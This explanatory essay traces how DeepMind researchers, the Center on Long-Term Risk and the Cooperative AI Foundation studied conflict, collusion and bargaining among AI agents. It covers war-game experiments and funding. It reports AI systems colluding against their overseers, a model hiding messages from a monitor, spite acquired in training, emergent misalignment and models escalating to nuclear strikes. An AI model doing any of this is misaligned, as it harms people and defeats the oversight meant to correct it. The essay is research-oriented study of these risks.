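Most of the failures that DeepMind's researchers studied caused losses that built up over many encounters, which left time to change the rules. A company whose agents do badly in a market, for example, can usually retrain them and try again. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) was more afraid of failures that might happen once and leave nobody able to correct them.

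| | DeepMind's researchers | CLR |
|---|---|---|
| **Typical failures** | Agents use up a shared resource, leave the work to others, shut others out or collude against outsiders | AI systems go to war, carry out threats or bind themselves early to bad bargaining positions |
| **How the damage arrives** | Mostly through many small losses | Possibly in a single encounter |
| **Systems in mind** | Mostly present and near-future agents | Transformative AI |
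| **What makes it bad** | People end up worse off than they needed to be | It could cause suffering on an enormous scale |

The difference comes partly from how far ahead each group was looking. DeepMind's researchers mostly considered problems that already existed or soon would, such as overfishing and traffic among self-driving cars. CLR was planning for systems that might be able to destroy far more than any present-day agent.

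The groups also had different values. Dafoe and colleagues wanted to improve the joint welfare of those involved, and by that standard an empty fishery is a serious loss. CLR prioritized preventing extreme suffering, which a carried-out threat is more likely to cause than an empty fishery is.

But the two lists overlap. Dafoe and colleagues wrote about arms control and pandemics as well as traffic, and someone who shares their values could still put war between AI systems at the top of the list. Whether that makes sense depends on the factual question of whether AI systems capable of starting such a war would also be able to avoid it.

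### Four conditions

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) took up this question in a series of posts, *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* An AGI (artificial general intelligence) is an AI system that can do any task that people routinely do. The series assumes without argument that conflict between AGIs, such as a "flash war", could destroy enough value to be worth thinking about. According to the series, the case for technical work to reduce such conflict is stronger for people who prioritize preventing s-risks.

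Even if such wars would be terrible, research on preventing them could be wasted. AGIs might avoid war without help, or ordinary alignment work might already be the best way to prevent it. Clifton and colleagues therefore set out four conditions. Conflict research is worthwhile only if at least one of the first two and at least one of the last two hold.

| Condition | How it could come true |
|---|---|
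| **Conflict isn't costly** for the AGIs | An AGI wants its rival to do badly |
| **Capabilities aren't sufficient** to avoid it | Early AGIs can start a war but cannot prove to each other what they will do |
| **Intent alignment isn't sufficient** to prevent it | A loyal AGI commits its overseers to a position that they would reject after more thought |
| **Intent alignment isn't necessary** to reduce it | Developers avoid rewarding spite, so that even an AGI with the wrong goals is less inclined to fight |

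The Center on Long-Term Risk's introduction to the series lists three kinds of research that might help. The first would improve cooperative abilities, for example with tools that let agents inspect each other. The second would help AI systems understand what people want from a negotiation, allowing for biases such as the "fixed-pie error", the assumption that whatever one side gains the other must lose. The third would influence the agents' own preferences.

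### Agents that don't mind fighting

The first condition holds in full only if at least one agent prefers conflict to every available deal. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, the second part of the series, Clifton gives two examples. A purely spiteful agent tries to make another agent's outcome as bad as possible. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its rival forever than accept any settlement except the one it prefers.

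Clifton thought these extremes unlikely, but milder versions also make war more likely because they leave fewer deals that both sides prefer to fighting. In Fearon's example, two countries are dividing $100, and war is worth $30 to each after its $20 cost. If each country also gets some satisfaction from the other's losses, fewer ways of dividing the money are better than war for both.

| Value to each country of a $1 loss to the other | Least each will accept | Deals that both accept |
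|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $30 | Any share from $30 to $70 |
| 50 cents | $43.33 | Any share from $43.33 to $56.67 |
| $1 | $50 | Only an even split, which is no better than war |

Moderate spite still leaves room for a deal here, but it makes mistakes more dangerous. If each country wrongly believes it has a 60 per cent chance of winning, two countries without spite will each accept $40, so they can still agree. Two countries that value each dollar the other loses at 50 cents will each insist on at least $53.33, so they go to war.

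AI systems could acquire spite by accident. Suppose two agents each have 10 points, and one can spend a point to destroy three of the other's. Doing so lowers its score to 9 but puts it two points ahead. A developer who keeps whichever agent scores higher will therefore favour agents that harm their rivals. Clifton also suggested that an AI system might learn from people's behaviour in disputes and copy biases that those people would not endorse.

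### Agents that would rather not fight

Most of the disagreement is about the second condition, whether AGIs that would be worse off fighting could still end up at war. The optimistic answer is that sufficiently advanced AI systems will be extremely good at cooperating with one another. Allan Dafoe called this the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" in private communication with CLR's researchers, though that does not show he believed it.

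There is a good case for the hypothesis. Private information and the inability to make credible commitments can lead rational governments to war, and software might overcome both. An AGI could make copies of itself and let a rival's copies examine them, and only the facts needed for a bargain would pass back to the originals. Two AGIs could also commit to a treaty by building a successor whose goal is to follow it, which Clifton calls a "value handshake".

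Sometimes being able to prove one's strength is enough to avoid war. Suppose that armies have strengths from 1 to 10 and any country can prove its own at no cost. A country with an army of 10 gains by doing so. Rivals then know that a country that stays silent has at most 9, so a country with 9 gains by proving its strength too. The same reasoning applies at each lower level, until rivals take silence as a sign of the weakest army. Economists call this *unravelling*. It can fail if proving one's strength also reveals a weakness, as in DiGiovanni and Clifton's example of the country with one badly defended site. But those countries could still avoid war by agreeing to disclose under certain conditions.

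Clifton gives several reasons why AGIs might fight anyway. Redesigning a system so that others can inspect it may take time, and an AGI that stops to do this could fall behind a rival that doesn't. Early systems may also be able to start a destructive war well before they can redesign themselves or examine each other. During that period, they might be little better than people at resolving disputes.

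More advanced systems could run into limits on computation. How willing a complex civilisation of AGIs is to fight may depend on too many factors to summarise, so a rival would have to run simulations that take a lot of computation to see what that civilisation would do in many different situations. The rival might also find it hard to check that the information it had received was true and complete.

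Agents can also fail through *miscoordination*, in which each misjudges what the other will do. With the payoffs in Clifton's agenda for Chicken, a driver does better on average by holding out if the other is more than 90 per cent likely to swerve. If two drivers each put that probability at 95 per cent, both hold out and crash, even though each chose sensibly given their beliefs. Commitment races show that binding promises don't remove the problem. Clifton suggests layers of fallback commitments, so that if two agents' first commitments clash, they try a second procedure for settling the matter, and then a third.

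Miscoordination is the most persuasive of these replies because better disclosure and stronger promises alone don't solve it. The replies about early AGIs describe a stage that might pass quickly, and the one about computation mostly concerns the far future. However, very capable agents might see the danger of miscoordination and agree on fallbacks before making any demands. The series shows that great ability doesn't guarantee peace, but it doesn't estimate how often capable agents would fight. Clifton and colleagues recognise this, and expect people to disagree mainly about how likely and how large such conflicts would be.

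Partial progress could even make things worse. Making commitments slightly more credible might lead to the extra threats Clifton had warned about in the agenda and increase losses overall, even if perfect commitment and disclosure would have prevented those losses.

### Whether alignment would be enough

An AGI that is trying to do what its overseers want has good reason to ask them before starting a war. Clifton and colleagues therefore consider what they call *unendorsed* conflict, which results from decisions that none of the overseers would approve after careful thought. Intent-aligned AGIs would cause such a conflict only if they either lacked some ability to cooperate or misunderstood what their overseers wanted, and consulting the overseers also failed to stop them.

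The series describes three ways this could happen. Developers might lock in a design that cannot solve problems of information and commitment. AGIs might unintentionally corrupt their overseers' preferences, so that the overseers approve something they would once have rejected. Or a catastrophe might leave the overseers unable to correct an AGI that has misunderstood them.

A government's AGI might report that a rival is about to commit itself to a demand, and recommend committing first. If the government has only an hour to decide and agrees, it may have bound itself to a war that it would have rejected after a month's study, even though the AGI told the truth and followed orders. Ordinary alignment work might not prevent this, because the mistake is in how the government and its AGI reason about bargaining.

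One objection is that researchers could leave such problems until they have aligned AI assistants, which might do the same work much faster. Clifton and colleagues take this seriously enough to recommend putting off questions that can wait and concentrating on how people should use those assistants when they arrive. But assistants can't help with a commitment that somebody has already made, and a bad start could distort all the later thinking about how to bargain. Clifton proposes an "overseer's manual" on which kinds of reasoning about commitments people should encourage or discourage in their AI systems. The series suggests that the manual might rule out some topics altogether, such as distant superintelligences.

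This reply justifies work on a fairly small set of early decisions, but much of CLR's broader theory could wait. It also assumes that the assistants will be aligned. If alignment fails first, developers would need to know whether they can still make a misaligned system less inclined to fight.

Clifton and colleagues think developers might be able to make AI systems less inclined to harm each other without fully controlling their goals. They imagine two AI systems, each guarding a vault, whose developers repeatedly keep whichever gets the higher reward. The developers can't predict exactly what goals the systems will learn, but they can predict that this competition will favour systems that harm each other. Ending the competition would remove that pressure, even if the systems still learned the wrong goals.

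This works only if training shapes an AI system's goals before the system learns to behave well merely because it knows it is in training. After that, its behaviour may reveal little about its goals, and rewards may no longer change them. The argument also assumes that spite towards one training partner would extend to others. Both assumptions are plausible, but the series supports them with reasoning and an analogy to human evolution, not with experiments.

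### Cooperation against people

AI systems that cooperate extremely well might use that ability against people. Clifton and colleagues mention this in a footnote and leave it aside, though it affects the value of the research they recommend. Being able to read each other's code and build a joint successor would help two AGIs avoid a war, but it would also help them agree on a plan that their overseers would want to stop, and trust each other to carry it out.

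The super-cooperative hypothesis is therefore reassuring only if the AGIs' overseers remain in control, in which case it removes much of the reason to fear war. If the overseers lose control, people might face a united group of AI systems instead of several rival ones. Dafoe and colleagues had warned in 2020 about collusion at the expense of outsiders, who in this case would be all humans.

Some proposals are more likely than others to help AI systems conspire. A tool that lets any two systems inspect each other in private could do so, while training that doesn't reward spite seems to give conspirators little help. Safe Pareto improvements fall in between. They can make a clash less harmful without giving agents a shared goal, but the versions that need the most transparency could also help agents conspire.

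### Google DeepMind's safety papers of 2025

In April 2025 Google DeepMind, as the merged company had become, set out its plan for preventing severe harm from AGI. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, divide the risks into four areas:

- **Misuse:** a person uses an AI system to cause harm.
- **Misalignment:** an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.
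- **Mistakes:** an AI system causes harm without realising it.
- **Structural risks:** harm arises from the way several people, organisations or AI systems interact, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

The paper covers misuse and misalignment but not the other two areas. Rohin Shah, who had commented on CLR's agenda, was the lead author, and Dafoe was a co-author. Shah and colleagues explain that structural risks often need separate solutions. They say a single AI developer can do little about these risks because they often require new norms or institutions, but better alignment techniques would at least make such solutions easier to carry out.

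CLR's scenarios fit this scheme awkwardly. A war between two loyal AGIs looks like a structural risk because misalignment doesn't cause it. But a later section of the paper limits structural risks to harms that nobody intends and that develop slowly enough to leave plenty of time to act. Its examples include AI companions that draw people away from friendships, a gradual loss of human control, and technology that makes deniable attacks easier. Depleted commons would fit this definition better than executed threats, since an AGI that carries out a threat intends the harm, and a flash war would leave no time to act.

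A second paper from the company, *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), focuses on interactions between agents. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of many weaker agents. To write a financial report, for example, one agent might find a firm's filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, while a fourth coordinates the work. Together they could do something that none could do alone, and people might not notice at first how capable the group had become.

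Tomašev and colleagues worry about collusion, failures of coordination, and groups of agents that gain too much power or improve themselves too quickly. They propose having agents trade in controlled markets partly closed off from the outside world. This proposal builds on *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), which classifies such markets by whether people design them or they arise on their own, and by how easily activity crosses their boundaries.

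These markets would have taxes on harmful side effects, automatic brakes and checks on each agent's identity. An agent might also have to deposit a bond before taking on an important task, and lose it if an independent AI overseer found malicious or negligent behaviour. If an agent could gain 5 by breaking an agreement and had a 50 per cent chance of being caught, a bond of more than 10 would make cheating unprofitable.

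The December paper proposes many of the institutions that the April paper had described as hard for a developer to create. But only one of its five authors, Sébastien Krier, also worked on the April paper, so it is better read as a different group's view than as a change of company policy. The December paper is also closer to DeepMind's earlier work than to CLR's. A bond deters cheating, but it doesn't help two honest agents who disagree about what deal is fair. It also needs somebody strong enough to hold the money and enforce the rules, and in CLR's worst scenarios no such authority exists. Tomašev and colleagues raise the related danger that powerful people or the patchwork AGI itself might take control of whoever enforces the rules.

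### How language models behave in nuclear crises

Recent experiments show that language models can understand a rival quite well and still escalate. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, each leader predicted the other's next move, announced an intended action, and then privately chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The chosen action didn't have to match the announcement. Occasionally a random accident made an action more aggressive than the leader had chosen, and only that leader knew it was an accident.

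| Share of each model's games in which it | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further** | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| **Threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further** | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| **Reached all-out nuclear war** | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, though the model had already chosen very aggressive actions. The models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, but none ever did, even when losing. Threats provoked the other side to escalate more often than they persuaded it to back down. Conflict sped up in games where both sides seemed credible, which counts against the idea that credibility alone brings peace.

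GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline and used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of them. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 per cent. This fits Clifton's argument that time pressure can make agents lose too much by holding back, although the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

The models were often good at predicting each other. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts missed by an average of 85 points on a scale up to 1,000. But announcements in Payne's game weren't binding, so it couldn't test what would happen if AI systems could make verifiable commitments. It also counted one side as the winner of every game, which may have encouraged the models to treat the crisis as a contest. And it compared models from different companies, so it can't show whether a model becomes more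 or less aggressive as it becomes more capable.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested more models but asked them for advice instead of having them play each other. Eight models answered 9,514 versions of 151 scenarios, five times each. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE 4.5 to 23 per cent for GLM-4.7. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

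All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. This matters for the argument about disclosure because, if a model might answer the same question differently the next time, a rival can't learn from one answer what the model will do in a crisis. The rival would have to estimate probabilities from many trials, which is a small version of the simulation problem Clifton described. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation in 58 per cent of its answers, more than any other model, but it was also the most likely to recommend using nuclear weapons, at 1.9 per cent.

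### Does greater capability bring more cooperation?

Older war games give some support to the optimists. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes one experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In another, GPT-4-Base escalated most, and it was the only model without further training based on human ratings. That result suggests that a model's training matters as well as its capability.

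Evidence from games about shared resources is mixed on whether more capable models cooperate more. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) notes that smaller models often take too much from a common resource, which suggests that ability helps. But in its own experiments, models trained to reason at length cooperated less than ordinary ones when each player could contribute to a shared fund or leave that to others. A model that reasons more carefully may be more likely to work out that it can gain by free-riding.

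*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* provides the clearest evidence that capable agents can fail to cooperate even when they have no reason to be selfish. Ten copies of a model each held different pieces of information, needed pieces from the others to complete tasks, and lost nothing by sharing. They were told to maximise the group's total revenue. To find out why some groups failed, the researchers automated either the requests for information or the sharing of it. The results below are percentages of the best possible performance.

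| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Sharing automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI o3** | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 79 | 99 | 89 |

OpenAI's o3 did almost perfectly once it no longer had to decide whether to share information, so it was able to do the task. It had failed because it withheld information that the other agents had asked for. A small bonus for sharing helped models that failed this way.

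The study tested only eight models, too few to show how general ability and performance are related. The correlation was 0.16, and a standard calculation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the true relationship could be strong in either direction. The study provides better evidence that a capable model can fail to cooperate than that capability makes no difference.

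None of these experiments gave agents the abilities that the super-cooperative hypothesis depends on. To test the hypothesis, researchers could take several generations of models from each of several developers and have models from different developers bargain with each other. If a pair failed to reach a deal, the result would be a destructive conflict. Some pairs would be able to make binding commitments, some to prove facts about themselves, some both and some neither. Half the games would have a deadline.

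If conflict fell towards zero in newer generations once agents had both tools, even under a deadline, that would strongly support the optimists and make separate research on conflict harder to justify. CLR's view would gain support if conflict levelled off well above zero, or if newer models used their commitments mainly to make threats. Researchers would also have to record the size of the losses, because if newer models fought a tenth as often but each conflict did 20 times as much damage, the average loss would double.

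The same set-up could test the argument for waiting. A weaker model would bargain first and could make binding commitments, and a stronger model would then take over. It would be reasonable to leave more of the work to later systems if the stronger model could usually repair bad commitments, but otherwise early mistakes would deserve attention now.

Finally, researchers could have the agents that were best at avoiding conflict act as rival sellers, with human customers who lose if the sellers fix prices. If those agents competed honestly, developers could promote their cooperative skills with less worry. If they colluded more than the other agents did, making AI systems better at avoiding conflict would also make them better at working together against people.

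## Where the two groups came together

Late in 2020 the two groups began to draw on the same people, and soon afterward on the same funding. That year NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, hosted the first Cooperative AI workshop, which included an early version of Oesterheld and Conitzer's work on safe Pareto improvements. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* lists this work among the year's research, with a note that Oesterheld had developed some of the ideas at CLR's predecessor, the Foundational Research Institute.

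CLR was also looking for ways to get more people working on the problems it studied. It considered spinning off a machine learning lab for multi-agent safety and was talking to several universities about founding an institute, perhaps on decision theory and AI.

### The Cooperative AI Foundation

In their *Nature* commentary of 4 May 2021, Dafoe and five others announced a new charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation. The Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit, committed $15 million to it, about eight times CLR's 2021 budget. The foundation's stated mission was to support research to improve the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI for the benefit of all humanity.

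The Cooperative AI Foundation named five prospective trustees on an early version of its website. Three of them, Allan Dafoe, Gillian Hadfield and Eric Horvitz, had co-written the commentary. The other two were Dario Amodei, who led Anthropic, then a new AI company, and Ruairi Donnelly, who chaired CLR's board.

Donnelly was one of several connections to CLR. According to CLR's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, its staff advised the Swiss donor on grants, and the donor made the $15 million commitment partly on their recommendation. Three of CLR's staff then formed a team to set up the foundation. The donor had also invested in Anthropic, again partly on CLR's recommendation, and one of the prospective trustees led that company.

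The donor also gave CLR grants of about $1.24 million, according to *CLR's Annual Report 2021*. That equals roughly two-thirds of CLR's 2021 budget, and CLR warned that it might face serious difficulties if the support stopped.

So CLR clearly helped create the foundation. Its influence on the foundation's priorities is less clear, since CLR claimed only that its advice was part of the reason for the grant. The foundation's mission also has more in common with Dafoe's commentary than with CLR's agenda, because the stated aim is to benefit everyone, without singling out suffering.

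The donor has since changed its name twice, which makes the connection easy to miss. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Polaris Ventures* dates the first change to July 2022, when the donor had about $200 million in assets. It is now called Macroscopic Ventures, and the Cooperative AI Foundation credits the original $15 million to it under that name.

### The lab at Carnegie Mellon

The Cooperative AI Foundation's first major grant was $500,000 for the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University, according to the foundation's *Announcements*. The Center for Emerging Risk Research gave the lab another $3 million in September 2021, partly on CLR's recommendation. Vincent Conitzer, Oesterheld's co-author on safe Pareto improvements, leads the lab.

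The lab aims to develop a game theory suited to advanced, autonomous AI agents, with a focus on cooperation. Economists developed much of the existing theory with people and firms in mind, not programs that can read one another's code or interact with copies of themselves.

CLR reported that it had helped set up the lab. It had been discussing an institute with universities a year earlier, so the lab probably grew out of those talks.

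The foundation also gave $200,000 to support Christian Schroeder de Witt, a specialist in multi-agent reinforcement learning who was joining Jakob Foerster's new lab at Oxford. Foerster had helped invent LOLA, one of the two algorithms in CLR's experiments on normative disagreement. The foundation's early grants therefore supported both the kind of theory CLR favoured and the kind of learning research DeepMind's researchers had pursued since 2017.

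### People who crossed over

Dafoe is the clearest personal link between the groups. By November 2021 he had moved to DeepMind and co-written the normative disagreement paper with Clifton and four others associated with the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). CLR also acknowledged his comments on drafts of the 2022 series on AGI conflict. But Dafoe came from political science and had no part in the 2017 experiments, so his involvement is weak evidence of what Leibo or the other DeepMind researchers thought about bargaining.

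Lewis Hammond was a doctoral student at Oxford when he took part in CLR's summer research fellowship in 2021, and he joined the team setting up the new foundation soon afterwards. He is now its research director.

By February 2025, Clifton had a formal role at the foundation, which he listed as an affiliation alongside CLR. He now sits on its board and works mainly at Macroscopic Ventures, the foundation's original donor.

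Thore Graepel, a co-author of both 2017 DeepMind papers, joined the board in October 2025. Norman and Hammond (2025), in *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees*, credit him with co-writing two papers that launched cooperative AI as a field. He had recently returned to Google DeepMind from a biotechnology company to lead a team working on "post-AGI futures".

Dafoe, Hadfield and Horvitz are still trustees of the Cooperative AI Foundation, along with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador. Amodei and Donnelly are no longer listed. Leibo, Hughes and Conitzer are advisers. People from both original groups can therefore influence what the foundation funds, though they don't necessarily agree.

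### What each side had taken from the other by 2023

CLR used DeepMind's methods before it adopted the field's name, Cooperative AI. In 2020 it began building a collection of learning algorithms and test environments, because it thought the existing environments left out the cooperation problems it cared about most. In 2021 it ran the experiments on normative disagreement and presented them at two NeurIPS workshops, one of them on Cooperative AI.

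By 2022 CLR was also testing language models, and its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* described work on what it called the first Cooperative AI dataset for evaluating them. The next year, Clifton reported that CLR and outside collaborators had developed *Welfare Diplomacy*, a version of the board game Diplomacy meant to be better suited to research on cooperation. DeepMind's researchers had used the ordinary game to study contracts and broken promises. The Cooperative AI Foundation says it later gave about $151,000 to a New York University project that uses the new version to test how quickly agents can adapt to unfamiliar partners.

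In its 2022 review, CLR took some credit for building up the field of Cooperative AI. But its series on AGI conflict used the term narrowly, to mean making self-interested agents better at cooperating without changing their preferences. This included tools for mutual inspection but not training that avoids rewarding spite, which CLR put in a separate category. By that definition, the guilt and envy that Hughes and colleagues gave their agents would not count as Cooperative AI, because they change the agents' preferences.

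CLR's influence on the cooperative AI field is harder to establish. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* already included commitment among its four capabilities and discussed bargaining, so CLR cannot have introduced either idea to the field, though it may have changed the emphasis. The foundation now aims for "differential progress", meaning research that improves cooperative abilities more than abilities that also help agents harm others, for example by making threats.

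In 2021, CLR started to work out what differential progress on cooperation would mean, and hoped the results would feed into the foundation's benchmarks. This suggests that CLR had some influence on the foundation, but the foundation could have taken the idea from Dafoe and colleagues, who had warned about the same dual-use problem in 2020. CLR's more general arguments seem to have had less reach, as it reported that its 2022 series on AGI conflict received little engagement.

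### *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*

The two groups' fullest joint work is the foundation's first technical report, which Hammond and 43 co-authors published in February 2025. Clifton was one of six organisers, and Leibo, Hughes and Oesterheld were major contributors. Seven authors listed Google DeepMind as an affiliation and only Clifton listed CLR, although Hammond and another organiser, Euan McLean, had been CLR fellows in 2021. Authors did not have to endorse every claim, so the report is a better guide to what the two groups could discuss together than to what each member believed.

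Hammond and colleagues sort failures first by whether people want the agents to cooperate. If people want them to compete and they cooperate, the failure is *collusion*. If people want them to cooperate and they don't, the failure is *miscoordination* when the agents have the same goal and *conflict* when their goals differ but leave room for mutual gain.

To show miscoordination, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which have cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which have them pull over to the left. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Separate training was enough to cause failure, even though there was no reason for either copy to block the ambulance and no dispute about fairness.

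The report illustrates collusion with the German petrol market, where many stations began setting prices by algorithm in 2017. Margins rose by 28 per cent where two stations competed, which strongly suggests that the algorithms had learned to keep prices high. Both groups had earlier treated collusion as a secondary concern, but Hammond and colleagues ranked it equally with the other two failures.

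Their definition of conflict covers any outcome that is not Pareto-optimal among agents with partly different goals, so it includes the failures that each group had started from. By this definition, agents are in conflict when they strip an orchard, go to war or insist on different concerts. A crash in Chicken also counts, although Clifton and colleagues had called it miscoordination in 2022.

The definition fits threats less well. In Clifton's example, carrying out a threat counts as conflict because both sides would have been better off if the target had paid. But successful extortion is Pareto-optimal, since any other outcome would be worse for the threatener. On a strict reading, a world where every target pays would therefore be free of conflict, even though the report lists extortion among its examples.

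Hammond and colleagues also name seven risk factors, conditions that make these failures more likely. They don't assign the factors to research traditions, so the last column is inferred from the sources they cite and the problems they list.

| Risk factor | Example | Closest tradition |
|---|---|---|
| **Information asymmetries** | Two sides fail to agree because each hides what it would accept | CLR, through Fearon and the economics of bargaining |
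| **Commitment and trust** | An agent binds itself to a threat by mistake | CLR, though also one of Dafoe and colleagues' four capabilities |
| **Selection pressures** | Competition in training favours harmful dispositions | Both |
| **Destabilising dynamics** | Agents that adapt to one another set off a market crash | Complex systems, with a link to DeepMind's work on agents that learn together |
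| **Network effects** | An error spreads from one agent to many | Complex systems |
| **Emergent agency** | A group acquires a goal that no member has | Complex systems |
| **Multi-agent security** | Many agents attack a target at once | Computer security |

About half of the list comes from outside both programmes. Hammond and colleagues added ideas from complex systems and security because they thought game theory alone would not cover some of the risks.

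### What the joint report settles and leaves open

Hammond and colleagues are closer to CLR than to the optimists on whether more capable agents will avoid conflict. They expect better communication and reasoning to reduce miscoordination, but they think conflict and collusion might get worse, because those failures come from agents' incentives rather than a lack of ability. They compare AI systems to adults, who can stop children from fighting but still have conflicts of their own. They also accept that AI could help, for instance by finding settlements people would miss or by monitoring agreements.

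The report criticizes both groups' remedies. Its authors argue that changing agents' goals or requiring them all to learn in the same way is unlikely to help if rival companies build the agents independently. That objection applies to inequity aversion, which Hughes and Leibo had proposed in 2018. The authors nevertheless list it as a promising kind of "cooperative disposition", and suggest that developers might at least remove tendencies such as vengefulness through their choice of training data. They describe many of the results on transparency and credible commitment, which CLR had relied on, as still theoretical.

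They leave open the disagreement about which games to study. Because they define conflict by its outcome, their definition doesn't distinguish an agent that was tempted to cheat from one that had a different idea of a fair deal. They discuss both causes, citing the 2017 social dilemma paper for one and the normative disagreement paper for the other, but don't estimate which is more common. In a footnote, they acknowledge that even the language of choosing between equilibria is contentious.

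Another unsettled problem the authors raise is which commitments people should allow AI agents to make. An agent that can bind itself could use that power to make threats, or to protect itself by committing never to give in to them, as some governments do with kidnappers. A ban on all binding commitments would remove both the threats and this defence.

Collusion could also undermine several safety methods that depend on AI systems not cooperating, such as having one model check another's work. In one experiment the report describes, GPT-4 passed hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26 per cent of the time. Hammond and colleagues call for tests of which safety methods are most vulnerable to collusion, and for better evidence on how likely and how severe multi-agent failures are. Without that evidence, the report is little help in weighing a common but mild failure against a rare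 catastrophe.

### Suffering, threats and current priorities

The two organisations still differ most in their values. The Center on Long-Term Risk prioritises reducing involuntary suffering and holds that large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering. The foundation is concerned with the benefit of all. In the 2025 report's discussion of shared resources, "welfare" means how far a group of agents achieves its goals, and explicitly not wellbeing. Two AI systems could score well on that measure even if their agreement caused people or animals to suffer.

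CLR was still concerned about suffering during the joint work. In 2021 it explained that it left much of its research unpublished because it thought drawing attention to s-risks could be harmful. It had also agreed to communication guidelines with a large donor, Open Philanthropy, under which it would consider focusing on practical questions where possible. Readers of CLR's technical papers might therefore see little of the motive behind them.

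Clifton stepped down as CLR's executive director in January 2025. *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (Clifton, Cook and Taylor, 2025) explains that Clifton had become convinced that people cannot tell whether efforts to reduce s-risks would, on balance, reduce suffering or add to it. CLR's other conceptual researchers had reached a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not, and Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor took over to continue the mission.

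The new leaders looked for research that AI companies would find useful. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* include a possible programme on how models behave in long negotiations, since CLR had "long focused on conflict as a major risk factor for s-risk". CLR instead chose to study "personas", the characters that language models take on.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), much of that work concerned *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it malicious more generally. CLR also studied whether training a model in games of pure conflict makes it spiteful in other settings. This would test Clifton's earlier suggestion that competition leads to spite. The Cooperative AI Foundation supported this research with a £74,344 grant.

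Threats and bargaining remain the other main subject of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). Its *Summer Update 2026* reported that CLR had published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements in April and had begun testing whether models would make commitments that unwisely rule out such improvements. CLR was also drafting proposals for AI companies, but very limited staff capacity was slowing the work. It planned to run a four-week course in August to train more people, and it invited researchers in cooperative AI to apply. Its work on personas was narrowing to malevolent ones.

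The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research on threats, but also work on helping people cooperate, which CLR has never made a priority. By July 2025 the foundation's grants included 639,830 Swedish kronor for work at Uppsala University on measuring AI systems' ability to coerce, and about $214,000 for work at Harvard on AI that helps negotiators in humanitarian crises. In June 2026, according to its blog, the foundation launched a $10 million funding call with Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and ARIA, a British government research agency. Google DeepMind's researchers had earlier taken part in the foundation as individuals, but the call made the company itself a partner.

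The interests of the original donor, Macroscopic Ventures, have stayed closer to CLR's. The EA Forum's page on the donor lists its concerns as existential risks from conflict, misuse of AI by malevolent people, and the welfare of AI systems. Macroscopic Ventures gave away around $30 million in 2025, twice its original commitment to the foundation.

The Cooperative AI Foundation may change direction again. *Chief Executive Officer*, its spring 2026 advertisement for its first chief executive, described its mission as being able to "understand and control" how far AI systems cooperate. In 2021 it had wanted simply to make them better at cooperating. The new wording leaves room for preventing collusion as well as conflict. The advertisement added that AI had advanced faster than expected and that even the foundation's idea of what cooperative AI means might have to evolve. *CAIF Appoints First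 CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) reports that the foundation chose Brigit Goebelbecker of the UK AI Security Institute, with a start date of October 2026.
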